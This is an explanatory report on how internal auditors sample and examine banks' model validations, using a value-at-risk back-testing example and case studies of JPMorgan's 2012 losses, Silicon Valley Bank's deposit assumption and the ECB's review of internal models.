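The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for the OCC's own examiners, gives a way to choose a sample size that supports a particular claim. The examiner first picks a tolerance rate *p*, which is the defect rate she wants to show the bank does not exceed, and a confidence level *C*. If the true defect rate were *p*, the chance of drawing *n* clean files in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

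*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerance rate of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, the result is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. If the auditors draw 59 files at random and find no defects, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the defect rate is below 5 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent or higher, a sample of 59 would come up clean less than 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 10 percent takes 29 clean files, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299. With 25 clean files, the auditors can say only that the rate is below about 11 percent.

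A single defective validation among the 59 would weaken the claim, raising the upper limit on the defect rate from 5 percent to about 8 percent. The OCC forbids its examiners to change the tolerance rate or confidence level after selecting the files, so that they can't adjust the claim to fit the result.

The formula doesn't depend on how many models the bank has, so it gives 59 for both 400 models and 4,000. The OCC uses the method for populations of about 100 or more. At 400 models, it slightly overstates the risk of missing defects. It puts the chance that a sample of 25 files includes none of the 40 defects at 7.2 percent, when the exact chance is 6.6 percent.

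All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every defective validation she reads. If she notices only half of them, 59 apparently clean files support the claim that less than about 10 percent of validations are defective, rather than 5 percent. An auditor who only checks for a signature would notice far fewer than half, and could review a very large sample and still learn little about the quality of the validations.

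### Why auditors also choose models deliberately

A random sample of 59 would include only about six of the bank's 40 high-risk models, and any particular model, such as the one for loan losses, would have an 85 percent chance of being left out. The 5 percent limit also treats every defect alike. It would allow defects in 20 of the 400 models, and a random sample with no defects gives no assurance that those 20 are all minor models.

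So auditors also pick some models on purpose, which the OCC calls judgmental sampling. At the hypothetical bank, they might choose 15 high-risk models that support the largest portfolios, have changed recently or did badly in earlier reviews. If three of the 15 have defective validations, the auditors can report those three and ask for corrections. They can't conclude that a fifth of the bank's validations are defective, because they chose models they expected to have problems. If they find no defects in the 15, they also can't conclude that the 360 minor models were validated properly, since validators may take more care with important models.

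In a similar example in the OCC's booklet, a bank is still recording interest as income on 100 troubled commercial loans. The examiners choose 24 of them, including all four in the two riskiest categories, and find that the bank should have stopped recording interest on those four and on one of the other 20. They may report five errors in 24 loans, but they may not use that result to estimate the error rate among all 100.

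The best solution is to keep the two samples separate, reporting the random one as a rate and the chosen one as a list of cases. Alternatively, the auditors could read the files on all 40 high-risk models, so that they need no inference about that group, and draw 59 at random from the remaining 360. At two days per file, these 99 files would take 198 days of auditors' time, so a small department may have to settle for a weaker claim.

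### Reporting and follow-up

The IIA recommends a written report, with a copy to the board, that sets out the audit's objectives, scope, results and conclusions, along with recommendations or an action plan. If the auditors found no material weakness, the board will typically need only a summary.

A useful finding describes a problem and explains its cause. For the seven late validations, the auditors might report that the policy requires annual validation, that seven high-risk models missed it without an approved exception, and that nobody in the validation unit is responsible for tracking due dates. The board can then see that hiring another validator might not help.

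The Federal Reserve expects auditors to monitor management's corrective action and then confirm in a follow-up review that it addressed their recommendations. If controls are inadequate, auditors may recommend restricting the business concerned until managers fix them. The audit committee, the group of directors that oversees internal audit, should be told how old each issue is, whether it is overdue and what caused it.

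Suppose the bank's managers report six months later that validators have reviewed all seven overdue models. The auditors would read the seven new reports and repeat the date comparison on all 400 models. If five others have become overdue, the managers have cleared the backlog without fixing its cause.

### A public example: the Federal Reserve's own models

Banks keep their internal audit reports confidential, but the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015) describes a comparable review. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. The OIG assessed whether the Federal Reserve validated these models in line with SR 11-7, which was still in force at the time. The head of the supervision division expected Federal Reserve staff to follow SR 11-7 too.

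The OIG chose about 16 percent of the top-level models from the 2013–14 round of tests, favouring those with high risk ratings, full reviews and serious findings. For each model, OIG staff read two validation reports, one on the model's soundness and one on the controls around it, and interviewed one reviewer from each validation. They interviewed ten reviewers in total, which suggests a sample of about five models. They also read policies and spoke to managers, but did not need to rebuild any models.

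The OIG learned the most from comparing its interviews with the validation reports. Nine of the ten reviewers described something that had limited their validation, such as a lack of time or late access to data, but only three had recorded any limitation in their reports. One team had skipped validating a vendor's model because it was widely used and therefore trusted, and had left that decision out of its report. A manager who read only the reports could have placed too much confidence in the validations. Because the OIG chose its sample deliberately, the nine-in-ten figure can't be generalized to all of the roughly 85 reviewers, but the comparison established that the reports were leaving out important information.

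The OIG also found that models could change after validation. Reviewers worked part-time for a fixed period and then returned to their normal jobs, but developers could still get permission to make limited changes. Several reviewers said they could not check late changes before the models went into use, and some had not known about them. The Federal Reserve had since tightened its approval of such changes, but the validation unit received the log of changes only after the models were in use.

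The model inventory did not clearly show each model's purpose, when it had last changed, or when it had been validated. Development and validation officials gave different accounts of who had been responsible for maintaining it. The OIG was also concerned that validation of some models depended on very few specialists, and that reviewers received no formal feedback on their work. One reviewer's rating was low enough to require feedback before he took part again, but he received none and still validated models the following year.

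The validation unit had already identified several of these weaknesses in its own 2014 reviews. In one, it noted that the Federal Reserve typically required banks to correct similar problems, in some cases immediately.

The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General gathered evidence on the checks on individual stress-test models, but did not determine whether any of the models' estimates were wrong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also compared the Federal Reserve's management of these models with the Federal Reserve's own guidance for banks, including the principle that risk should be managed across the whole system of models as well as for each model.

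The OIG made eight recommendations, and management generally agreed with them. One was to add a section on limitations to the template for validation reports. The OIG checked the revised template in August 2015, closed that recommendation, and planned to follow up on the other seven. The inventory problems it reported in 2022 suggest that the rest of the supervision division had not learned from the earlier findings, but they do not show that the Federal Reserve failed to fix the 2015 problems, because they concerned different models.

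## How deep must audit go, and where have supervisors found it too shallow?

Audit depth is how far an auditor goes beyond confirming that a validation took place to judging whether it was any good. Depending on the depth, reviewing a validation file can take ten minutes or several months. Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 US guidance specifies a depth. The work can be sorted into five levels, though this is not an official scale.

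| Level | What the auditor does | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Finds the signed validation report | A validation took place |
| 2. Timeliness and completeness | Compares the report's date and contents with the bank's policy | The validators did everything on the list, on time |
| 3. Judgement of the tests | Asks whether the tests addressed the model's main weaknesses and whether the conclusion follows | The validators did good work, or did not |
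| 4. Reperformance | Repeats selected tests from the original records | The validators' results hold up, or do not |
| 5. Rival model | Builds a second model and compares the two | The bank's model is probably sound, or probably is not |

### One validation file at five depths

Each evening the hypothetical bank's trading-loss model estimates an amount, usually about $2 million, that the next day's loss should exceed only 1 percent of the time. Bankers call this amount value-at-risk and a day when the loss exceeds it an exception. There should be two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year, but there were six. The validator wrote that six was within normal variation and passed the model.

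If the days are independent, the chance that a correct model has six or more exceptions is one minus the chance that it has five or fewer:

1 − Σ (*k* = 0 to 5) C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*) ≈ 0.041

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The same 4.1 percent appears in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards that national authorities turn into rules for their own banks. At that rate, a bank with 25 correct models should expect one of them to reach six exceptions in a typical year, so the validator had a reasonable argument.

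An auditor who checks only that a report exists will find it signed and marked "approved" on the first page, but won't learn that there were exceptions.

An auditor checking for timeliness and completeness first confirms that the file is dated within the twelve months the policy allows, then checks its contents. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to document and explain every exception. It also counts a day as an exception if either the estimate or the trading result is missing. If two days were missing from this file, the count would rise from six to eight, which a correct model reaches in only 0.4 percent of years. A completeness check can therefore reveal a serious problem. But this file passes, because it covers all 250 days and the validator has written "market volatility" next to each of the six exceptions.

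An auditor who judges the tests would not accept "market volatility" as an explanation, because the model exists to measure it. She would also ask what "normal variation" meant and when the validator decided on it, since a validator who chose the standard after seeing the result could have passed almost anything. The OCC (2011) said banks' policies should promote standards for acceptable discrepancies.

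She would then compare the explanations for six exceptions. A correct model has exactly six in 2.7 percent of years. If losses exceed a faulty model's estimate on 2 percent of days, it has exactly six in 14.8 percent of years, so the result is about five and a half times as likely with that fault. If she had begun 90 percent sure that the model was correct, with this fault as the only alternative, she should now be about 62 percent sure, which gives her much less reason to approve it without further work.

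A stricter cut-off would still require judgement. If the bank rejected every model with six or more exceptions, it would reject 4.1 percent of correct models and still accept 61.6 percent of those with the 2 percent fault. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so it uses three zones. Five to nine exceptions fall in the amber zone, where supervisors should encourage the bank to present more information about its model before they act. The validator closed the inquiry at the point where the Basel standard calls for this information. Six exceptions also raise the multiplier in the bank's capital calculation from 1.50 to 1.76, or about 17 percent.

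The dates of the exceptions are more worrying than their number. Four of the six fell within ten trading days in March. If six exceptions were scattered at random over 250 days, the chance that any four would fall so close together is less than one in 500. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) acknowledged that counting exceptions relies on each day being independent of the others, so the count doesn't show clustering. The OCC told banks to check for clustering as well as frequency. A cluster suggests that the model adjusts too slowly when markets become turbulent, a serious weakness in a model meant to warn of trading losses. The validator had listed all the dates but had not tested them for clustering.

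The auditor can now report that the evidence in the file does not support the validator's conclusion, though she has not shown that the model is wrong. She needed only the file, some knowledge of trading models and perhaps two days.

To reperform the back-test, the auditor would collect the 250 daily estimates and trading results from the bank's original records and count the exceptions herself. She doesn't need to rerun the model, because its past estimates are on record. The Basel standard excludes fees and commissions from the trading result, since fee income can hide a trading loss. It also requires two counts, one using actual results and one using the results the bank would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The higher count applies. The validator wrote in his report only that he had used "daily profit and loss", so she can't tell from it whether he excluded fees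 and commissions or did both counts.

The auditor discovers that the person who ran the test left about $150,000 a day of client fees in the trading results. On three days, a trading loss of $2.05 million had therefore appeared as a loss of $1.9 million, just inside the $2 million estimate. Those three days bring the number of exceptions to nine. A correct model has nine or more exceptions in about 0.1 percent of years, so "normal variation" is no longer a plausible explanation. An auditor who only read the report could have asked about fees but could not have known that removing them would add three exceptions.

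Building a rival model would take the auditors much longer. They might build one that gives more weight to recent days. In March its estimate climbs to $3 million while the bank's stays near $2 million, and it has only three exceptions over the year. The comparison suggests a cause and a possible remedy, which no other level of audit does. But the auditors designed their model after seeing the March losses, so its good record that year is weak evidence that it will do well the next year. The bank also has a second model that nobody has validated.

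The possible error is large enough that the extra effort can be worthwhile. According to the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, if trading results followed a normal distribution, a loss estimate exceeded on 3 percent of days would be 1.88 standard deviations from the average, and one exceeded on 1 percent of days would be 2.33. A bank that reports $2 million at the 3 percent level should therefore be reporting about $2.5 million to meet the 1 percent standard. The gap could be wider in practice, because real trading losses tend to include more extreme days than a normal distribution allows.

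### Where the ban on duplication falls

The OCC wrote in 2011 that internal audit's role was "not to duplicate model risk management activities", but in the same section it gave auditors an important role in making sure that validation work was "conducted properly". Auditors cannot do that by checking only for a signature or only against a list of contents. The 2011 text therefore implied that auditors had to judge the tests as a minimum, at least in the files they chose to examine.

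An auditor who builds a second model for comparison is doing the validators' job, because benchmarking is part of validation. The 2011 guidance would then have barred her from assessing the overall framework.

Reperformance is harder to classify. Back-testing is also part of validation, so on a literal reading, an auditor who repeats a back-test is duplicating validation. That reading would make it very hard to find out whether validators' results were true. A more workable reading considers the work's purpose and extent. An auditor who repeats one test on a few files to learn whether she can trust the validators is auditing, but she becomes a second validator if she repeats every test on every model in order to approve the models herself.

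The auditor should word her finding to reflect the difference. In the trading example, she can cite the nine exceptions as evidence and report that the validator included fees, that the policy never defined the trading result, and that validation must reopen the file. The developers and validators still decide whether to recalibrate the model, replace it or restrict its use, but she should tell the board if they do nothing.

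In the 2026 guidance now in force, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies say that auditors "would generally not duplicate" work such as development or validation. "Generally" gives auditors slightly more room to repeat a test than the earlier guidance did, but the 2026 guidance does not call on them to do so.

The IIA's practice guide contains the same tension. In describing the auditor's role, the IIA says that auditors are "not accountable for performing or repeating any model risk activities". But in the detailed test program at the back, auditors have "independently performed the model's calculations to verify accuracy", repeated each step the bank took to combine and transform its data, and compared the results with the bank's own.

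The two passages are compatible if "accountable" is read strictly. Auditors aren't responsible for running the model, so the bank can't blame them for not doing so, but they may still recalculate something as evidence. The guide gives them little help in deciding how much to recalculate. Independently performing the calculations takes an afternoon for a loan-loss model that multiplies three columns, but it could mean building a full replica of a trading model that revalues thousands of positions under hundreds of market scenarios.

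A replica is also of limited use because it repeats the original model's method. It would expose a coding error, but it would respond just as slowly to turbulent markets. An auditor could therefore match the bank's $2 million estimate exactly without learning anything about the March cluster.

The IIA's tests are deepest for the most mechanical work, where auditors recalculate totals and repeat data transformations themselves. For outcomes analysis, the program has them confirm that the validators did it and that someone researched any discrepancies "as appropriate". An auditor following these steps on the trading file might check the arithmetic thoroughly and then accept "market volatility" as research. Only the words "as appropriate" would give her a reason to object. The guide's main text calls for more, including a check that validators could challenge the model effectively, so a good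 auditor would go beyond the program's wording, though a hurried one might not.

### What supervisors have criticised

Supervisors have complained about weak internal audit several times since the financial crisis. But most of the complaints concern audit in general, and the published evidence rarely shows how common the problem was.

The Federal Reserve based its policy statement of 23 January 2013 on what its staff had observed during and after the crisis. It described the practices it wanted audit functions to adopt, but published no count of banks or deficiencies. Several of these practices concern depth. Auditors were to judge whether the bank's risk limits were reasonable as well as whether managers stayed within them. They were to challenge management's policies, look for weaknesses that recurred across the bank, and check at least once a year whether their own staff had the knowledge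 the bank's business required. The statement does not single out models.

It does require substantive testing at one point: before auditors close a higher-risk issue, they must test the fix themselves, over a period long enough to show that it will last. If the bank revised its trading-loss model to respond faster, an auditor could have the revised model estimate losses for several past years that its developers did not use, and check those estimates against the actual results. She would learn more from this than from counting exceptions for three months. Over 63 trading days, a model with the 2 percent fault has a 64 percent chance of producing no more than one exception, compared with 87 percent for a correct model.

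Shallow audit can also weaken supervision. Under the 2013 statement, examiners who judge a bank's audit function effective may rely on its work and reduce or drop their own tests, though they should still consider extra work in high-risk areas. They do not rely on an audit function they judge ineffective. But if they wrongly judge an audit function effective, a validator's mistake could pass through both internal audit and supervision without anyone rechecking it.

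Seven months later, the Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* compared stronger and weaker practices at the largest banks. At the stronger ones, auditors reviewed every component of the capital planning process, tracked problems until managers fixed them, and had technical expertise, high standing and independence from management. Some banks had an internal audit group check data for accuracy. The paper was more relevant to models than the January statement, because capital plans depend on models, but it again gave no number of banks in either group.

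The Federal Reserve described failures of model validation in more detail than the other weaker practices. Some banks could not identify all the models in their capital plans. They had not formally reviewed all of them, including some with a large effect on the results, and their validators were neither independent nor able to evaluate models critically. An auditor working to the 2011 guidance should have found each of these problems. The Federal Reserve did not say whether auditors missed them or reported them and management did not act, so the paper is evidence of weak validation and only indirectly of shallow audit.

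The clearest published complaint about depth comes from ECB Banking Supervision. Its *On-site inspections 2018*, published in August 2019, analysed a year's findings from inspections at the large banks the ECB supervises. The ECB had been carrying out about 160 inspections a year. Inspectors rated each finding on a four-point scale of severity and placed 1,200 findings in the two most serious classes. Governance accounted for 26 percent of these.

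In a presentation of the same results, ECB Banking Supervision reported that 3 percent of the 1,200 findings, or about 36, concerned internal audit. These were mostly about how auditors planned, carried out and followed up their work. The ECB's list of weaknesses began with "insufficient depth of audit work performed" and also included poor follow-up of recommendations, weak risk assessments behind the audit plan, and audit plans that left out parts of the bank.

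The three percent figure may mean that most audit functions were sound, or it may be low because the inspections focused mainly on credit risk, then governance and IT. The ECB did not say how many of the 36 findings were about depth, or whether any involved models. Inspectors found serious cases of shallow audit, but the figures do not show how common it is.

*Internal audit functions* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2024) reported similar findings five years later, based on detailed reviews of individual banks and comparisons across them. Almost all the large banks had reporting lines that protected their auditors' independence, but some audit reports were "not exhaustive enough", and the ratings did not always match the severity of the problems. Several banks needed more auditors or more specialised skills, particularly in IT and cybersecurity. Auditors made up about 1 percent of staff on average.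 The ECB wrote "some", "several" and "many" instead of giving numbers of banks, and it was again describing audit in general.

The good practices it listed mostly concern what happens after auditors find a problem. At the better banks, auditors explained the root cause of each finding in their reports and stated in advance what evidence they would need to close it. If a business unit disputed a finding, the auditors kept their rating and recorded the disagreement in the report. In the trading case, the validator could argue that 4 percent events do happen, and the board would see his argument alongside the auditor's objection. A deep audit is of little use if managers can negotiate its findings away afterwards, and ECB Banking Supervision found that some banks still had no process for escalating such disputes.

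Neither the US model guidance of April 2026 nor the OCC's accompanying bulletin reports any findings on how deeply auditors examined models. After the April changes, examiners can no longer use the model guidance to criticise a bank's auditors for checking only for signatures. They could still use the 2013 statement to conclude that the bank's whole audit function is ineffective, but that is a much larger step than criticising one poor audit of models, and they may be reluctant to take it.

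None of these documents shows that auditors generally examined models too shallowly. JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and the ECB's review of internal models are more directly relevant to that question.

### The case for going deeper

The main argument for deep audits is that shallow ones fail in the same way as the validation they are meant to test. A careless validator can produce a punctual report with every section filled in, and an auditor who only compares it with a checklist will pass it. The validator and the auditor, who are supposed to be independent, will then both tell the board that the model is sound, even though only one person has thought about it. A checklist also would not have revealed the limitations that reviewers of the Federal Reserve's stress-test models left out of their reports.

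Depth also changes what validators expect. If auditors repeat a test on eight of the bank's 40 high-risk models each year, chosen at random, each file has a 20 percent chance of selection in any year and about a 67 percent chance of being selected at least once in five years. Validators who know this have a good reason to define the trading result properly from the start. The effect would disappear if auditors always chose the same models or announced their choices early.

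A director told that "model validation is effective" cannot tell whether the auditors examined the tests or only counted the reports. The auditors could state the depth of their work in the report with almost no extra effort. For example, they might write that they confirmed the dates of all 160 validations due that year, judged the tests in 59 of them and repeated tests in eight. If the board thinks that is too little, it can pay for more work.

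### The case against

Deeper audits take longer, so an audit department can cover fewer models. If judging the tests in a file takes two days, repeating selected tests takes ten and building a rival model takes 150 (all invented figures), the 198 days in the earlier sampling example would be enough to judge the tests in 99 files, repeat selected tests from 19 or build one rival model. A department that used all its time to build a rival to the trading-loss model would learn a great deal about that model but nothing new about the other 399.

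The skills are scarce, so more money does not entirely solve the problem. Anyone who can build a good trading-loss model can also work as a developer or validator, often for more pay. The IIA does not require every auditor to be an expert in model risk, and it suggests training where the team lacks knowledge. Outside specialists can fill only part of the gap, because the bank's own auditors still have to evaluate their work. With auditors at about 1 percent of staff, a bank with 20,000 employees would have roughly 200 to cover everything from branch cash to cybersecurity.

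Deeper work can also compromise the auditors' independence. Auditors who build a rival model have a stake in it. If the bank adopts their approach and it fails the next year, they must either criticise their own work or find someone else to do the audit. A milder version of the problem arises at banks too small to have separate validators. The IIA accepts that developers or users may run the validation tests there, and suggests that an independent party such as internal audit should then review the results. Those auditors may be the only outsiders who challenge the model, which is a strong reason for them to look closely, but the review also makes them part of the validation process they would normally assess.

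An audit team that merely repeated the validators' work would waste effort and do harm. Validators might take less care if they expected auditors to catch their mistakes, and managers could use one team's opinion against the other's. Auditors busy recalculating trading losses would also have little time to judge the validation system as a whole.

Another objection is that someone would have to check the deeper audit too. Banks partly address this by having internal audit itself assessed. The Federal Reserve expects an annual quality assessment by someone independent of the work under review, and the IIA recommends an external one at least every five years. These assessors can check whether auditors chose sensible tests to repeat, without running those tests again.

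### How much depth is enough

The objections are strong against rival models but much weaker against the two shallower levels of audit. Judging the tests takes only a couple of days per file, does not duplicate other work, and was enough to expose the unsupported pass in the trading example, so it should be the normal depth for every file that auditors open. Checks of dates and contents are still useful, mainly because auditors can run them on the whole inventory with little effort.

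Reperformance makes sense where the validator's conclusion depends on a number that the auditor can recalculate from existing records, and where a mistake would be costly. The trading back-test meets both conditions. Large banks' stress-test models often fail the first, because they predict losses in severe recessions, which are rare. The Federal Reserve noted this difficulty in 2013 and suggested sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models instead. An auditor could still repeat a sensitivity test, but she would learn only whether the validator had reported it correctly, not whether the forecast was right.

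On those terms, auditors could spend 118 days of the 198-day budget judging the tests in 59 randomly chosen files and the remaining 80 repeating tests on eight high-risk models. If they still suspect that a model is wrong, they can recommend that the validators build a rival model, then examine how well the validators did it. After a serious loss, however, the Federal Reserve's 2013 statement calls for auditors to evaluate management's explanation of what went wrong and, in some situations, to carry out their own investigation. The validators' work is then part of what needs explaining, so the bank may have good reason to bring in someone new to rebuild the model.

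## Did independent validation and audit catch bad bank models?

Independent validation and audit let some seriously flawed models through, including some at the largest banks in the United States and Europe. The number of flawed models they stopped is unknown. A model that validators reject before anyone uses it causes no loss and prompts no investigation, so nearly all the well-documented cases are failures.

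### JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. A task force of the bank's managers published its account of the losses in January 2013, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a bipartisan report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, accused the trading operation of ignoring risk limits, hiding losses and dodging oversight.

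The office measured its risk with value-at-risk, the same kind of estimate as in the trading-loss example. In January 2012 the office's positions pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and the office pressed for approval of a new model it had been developing since the previous year. JPMorgan's validators approved the model on 30 January, and the office's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept adding to their positions, and by the end of March the portfolio was about three times its size at the start of the year.

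According to the task force, the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before and did not get the help he asked for. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the apparent size of the change. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8 percent (10/210) instead of 9.5 percent (10/105). The task force concluded that the error probably lowered the value-at-risk, but could not establish by how much.

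The validators belonged to a separate Model Review Group. They noticed that the calculation was manual and prone to error, but approved it on the understanding that the office would automate it later. They also accepted limited back-testing. They did not compare the new model's estimates with the old one's because they reasoned that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate, although an estimate that halves while the positions stay the same needs an explanation. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the validators and might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

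In a report on 30 March, internal audit rated the London office's risk and valuation practices as needing improvement. It criticised the office for using unapproved models to measure risk and for weak checks on the prices that traders assigned to their positions. Internal audit examined the right subjects but reported too late. By then, the new value-at-risk model had been in use for two months, the portfolio had lost about $700 million, and the head of the office had told the traders to stop trading a week earlier. The formula error was found only after the losses.

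In a January 2013 enforcement order, the OCC found the bank's model risk management inadequate and its internal audit of the credit derivatives trading ineffective. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times. The bank had told the OCC about the new model, and the agency had not questioned it.

The faulty model removed the most prominent warning, but managers had plenty of other evidence that the positions were too large. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. An auditor who checked only for a signed approval would have found one. Reading the validation file would have revealed the thin back-testing and the missing comparison, but the auditor would have had to recalculate part of the spreadsheet to find the wrong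 divisor.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank once had more than $200 billion in assets. It invested much of its customers' money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its failure in March 2023 cost the US deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a summary published by beSpacific. In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed the bank's executives, its board and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors.

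One way to measure a bank's interest-rate risk is to estimate how much the value of its assets minus its liabilities would change if rates rose. The estimate depends heavily on how long the bank assumes customers will keep their deposits there, because deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise.

A hypothetical bank has $200 billion in assets, $180 billion in deposits and $20 billion in equity. If the assets behave like four-year bonds, a one-percentage-point rise in rates reduces their value by about 4 percent, or $8 billion. If the deposits behave like two-year debt, the value of the bank's liabilities falls by about 2 percent, or $3.6 billion. The net loss is $4.4 billion, or 22 percent of equity. If the bank instead assumes that the deposits behave like three-and-a-half-year debt, the value of its liabilities falls by $6.3 billion, and the net loss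 is only $1.7 billion, or 8.5 percent of equity. With a board limit of 15 percent, changing this assumption brings the bank back within the limit without any change in the securities it owns.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. Its model had shown breaches of the bank's own limits on and off since 2017. Citing a consultant's study and some in-house analysis, management lengthened the assumed life of the deposits instead of reducing the risk. The Federal Reserve's review called the change poorly supported. The deposits had grown too quickly to have a useful history, the bank's customers were unusual, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

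Supervisors had already criticised the bank's auditors. The Federal Reserve issued a finding on weak risk management and audit oversight of liquidity in November 2021, and another on the effectiveness of internal audit as a whole in May 2022, a month after the assumption changed. Examiners thought the auditors did not challenge management enough or review important risk functions promptly. Both findings required immediate attention, and both were still open when the bank failed. But they concern audit in general, and don't show whether the auditors had looked at the new deposit assumption.

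Supervisors issued the finding on the bank's interest-rate modelling only in November 2022, less than four months before the bank failed, and classified it as less urgent than the findings on audit. The bank had 31 open findings when it closed. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* reports that the Federal Reserve admitted it had not recognized how serious the deficiencies were, and that the bank stayed well rated.

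Weak audit may also have harmed supervision. Until February 2021, Silicon Valley Bank belonged to a group of mid-sized banks that the Federal Reserve monitored partly by using the work of their internal audit and other control functions.

The bank's original model worked reasonably well, since its risk estimates were above the limit for years. Better validation of that model would have changed little. The bank lacked someone with enough influence to make management act on the estimates, or at least to block the new assumption.

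### What the ECB found when it re-examined approved models

JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank attracted investigators because they had lost money, so they are poor evidence about ordinary models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers many more models. Starting in 2016, the ECB and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85 percent of the bank assets under the ECB's direct supervision. The inspectors examined models that supervisors had already approved for setting regulatory capital for credit risk, market risk and counterparty credit risk (the risk that the other party to a derivative contract defaults).

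The review produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. Inspectors put about 30 percent of them in the top two of the ECB's four severity grades. Severe findings were common in every type of model:

| Models examined | Subject | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small businesses | Probability of default | 67% |
| Loans to households and small businesses | Loss when a borrower defaults | 95% |
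| Loans to larger companies, banks and other groups with few defaults | Both of the above | 96% |
| Market risk | Value-at-risk method | About 60% |
| Counterparty credit risk | Validation and governance | 60% |

These percentages exaggerate how bad the models were. The average investigation had almost nine severe findings, so most investigations would contain at least one. The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, although some needed restrictions.

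The effect on capital is a better guide to how much the faults mattered. Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The ECB expected its restrictions, together with the model changes it approved during the review, to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. For the median bank, this would lower the ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by 0.51 percentage points, for example from 14 percent to 13.49 percent. The correction is substantial, but some of it came from the approved model changes, so the whole 12 percent can't be counted as error that validators missed.

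The ECB cautioned that some of the 5,800 findings reflected past differences in how national authorities had understood the requirements, or a lack of clear guidance, so the total is also not a count of validators' and auditors' mistakes. A validator might have correctly applied what her national supervisor had told her, and an ECB inspector might still have recorded a finding years later.

The ECB's findings also depend on which models it chose to inspect. It covered nearly all the market and counterparty models, but for credit risk it favoured large portfolios and models that seemed to perform badly. It judged performance partly from the work of the banks' own validators and auditors, so inspectors may have chosen some models because these internal checks had already identified a problem. The ECB did not report how many of its findings were new to the banks.

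The ECB also reviewed the governance of credit models at 55 banks, using documents, questionnaires and short visits. It raised 45 findings of outright non-compliance at 21 of them. Fourteen concerned validation, more than any other subject. Validators often lacked suitable tests or numerical thresholds for back-testing a model, measuring how well it separated good borrowers from bad, or checking its stability. At some banks the validation unit was not independent enough.

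Internal audit attracted less criticism and may have done better. At most four of the 45 findings concerned it. Some banks' auditors did not review the rating systems often or thoroughly enough to decide which needed a deeper examination. Some audit departments also lacked staff or the necessary knowledge. Besides the formal findings, the ECB identified 639 milder departures from its reading of the rules, and all 55 banks received letters about them.

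The review did not test whether weak validation caused the bad models. The ECB thought governance generally contributed less than modelling choices to unjustified differences between banks' capital figures, but acknowledged that it couldn't demonstrate this. It still told banks to strengthen independent validation so that someone would keep challenging the models after the inspectors left.

### Which faults cost the banks capital

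Inspectors can find many faults in a model that doesn't badly underestimate risk. In a 2026 ECB working paper, *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, Beyer and Kund investigated whether the number of faults or their severity explained the extra capital that supervisors demanded. They collected confidential records of 267 inspections of credit-risk models between 2014 and 2020. Each inspection had ended in a restriction that raised the bank's risk-weighted assets until it fixed the fault.

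Their sample covered 50 banks over 24 quarters. For each quarter, they counted a bank's open findings in each severity grade, from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). They estimated how these counts related to the increase in risk-weighted assets in the next quarter, measured as a share of the bank's total assets. They controlled for size, profitability, business mix, riskiness and spare capital, as well as lasting differences between banks and events that affected all banks at once.

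Only the F4 findings had a statistically significant effect. One additional F4 finding was associated with an increase in risk-weighted assets of about 0.05 percent of total assets, or €250 million at a bank with €500 billion in assets. The estimates for the other three grades were close to zero, including in tests that allowed for minor findings compounding severe ones.

This result is weaker than it first appears because the ECB's severity scale depends partly on a fault's actual or potential effect on capital. Inspectors are therefore more likely to give an F4 to a fault they expect to require a lot of capital, so it is unsurprising that F4 findings predict larger add-ons. The study is better evidence against the idea that many minor faults add up to a bad model.

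Beyer and Kund's result on data is more useful to auditors. Having at least one open finding on the rules for data quality and handling was associated with additional risk-weighted assets of about 0.63 percent of total assets, or roughly €3.2 billion for the same €500 billion bank. Data findings were graded F4 more often than other findings (8.4 percent versus 5.7 percent). The estimate for data findings lost statistical significance in one of the stricter checks, but Beyer and Kund warned against reading much into this because the sample covered few time periods.

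If bad data are a main cause of underestimated risk, auditors are well placed to help, because they can trace loans from the source file to the model and recount defaults without building a rival model. However, the US guidance now in force no longer includes evaluating data among their tasks.

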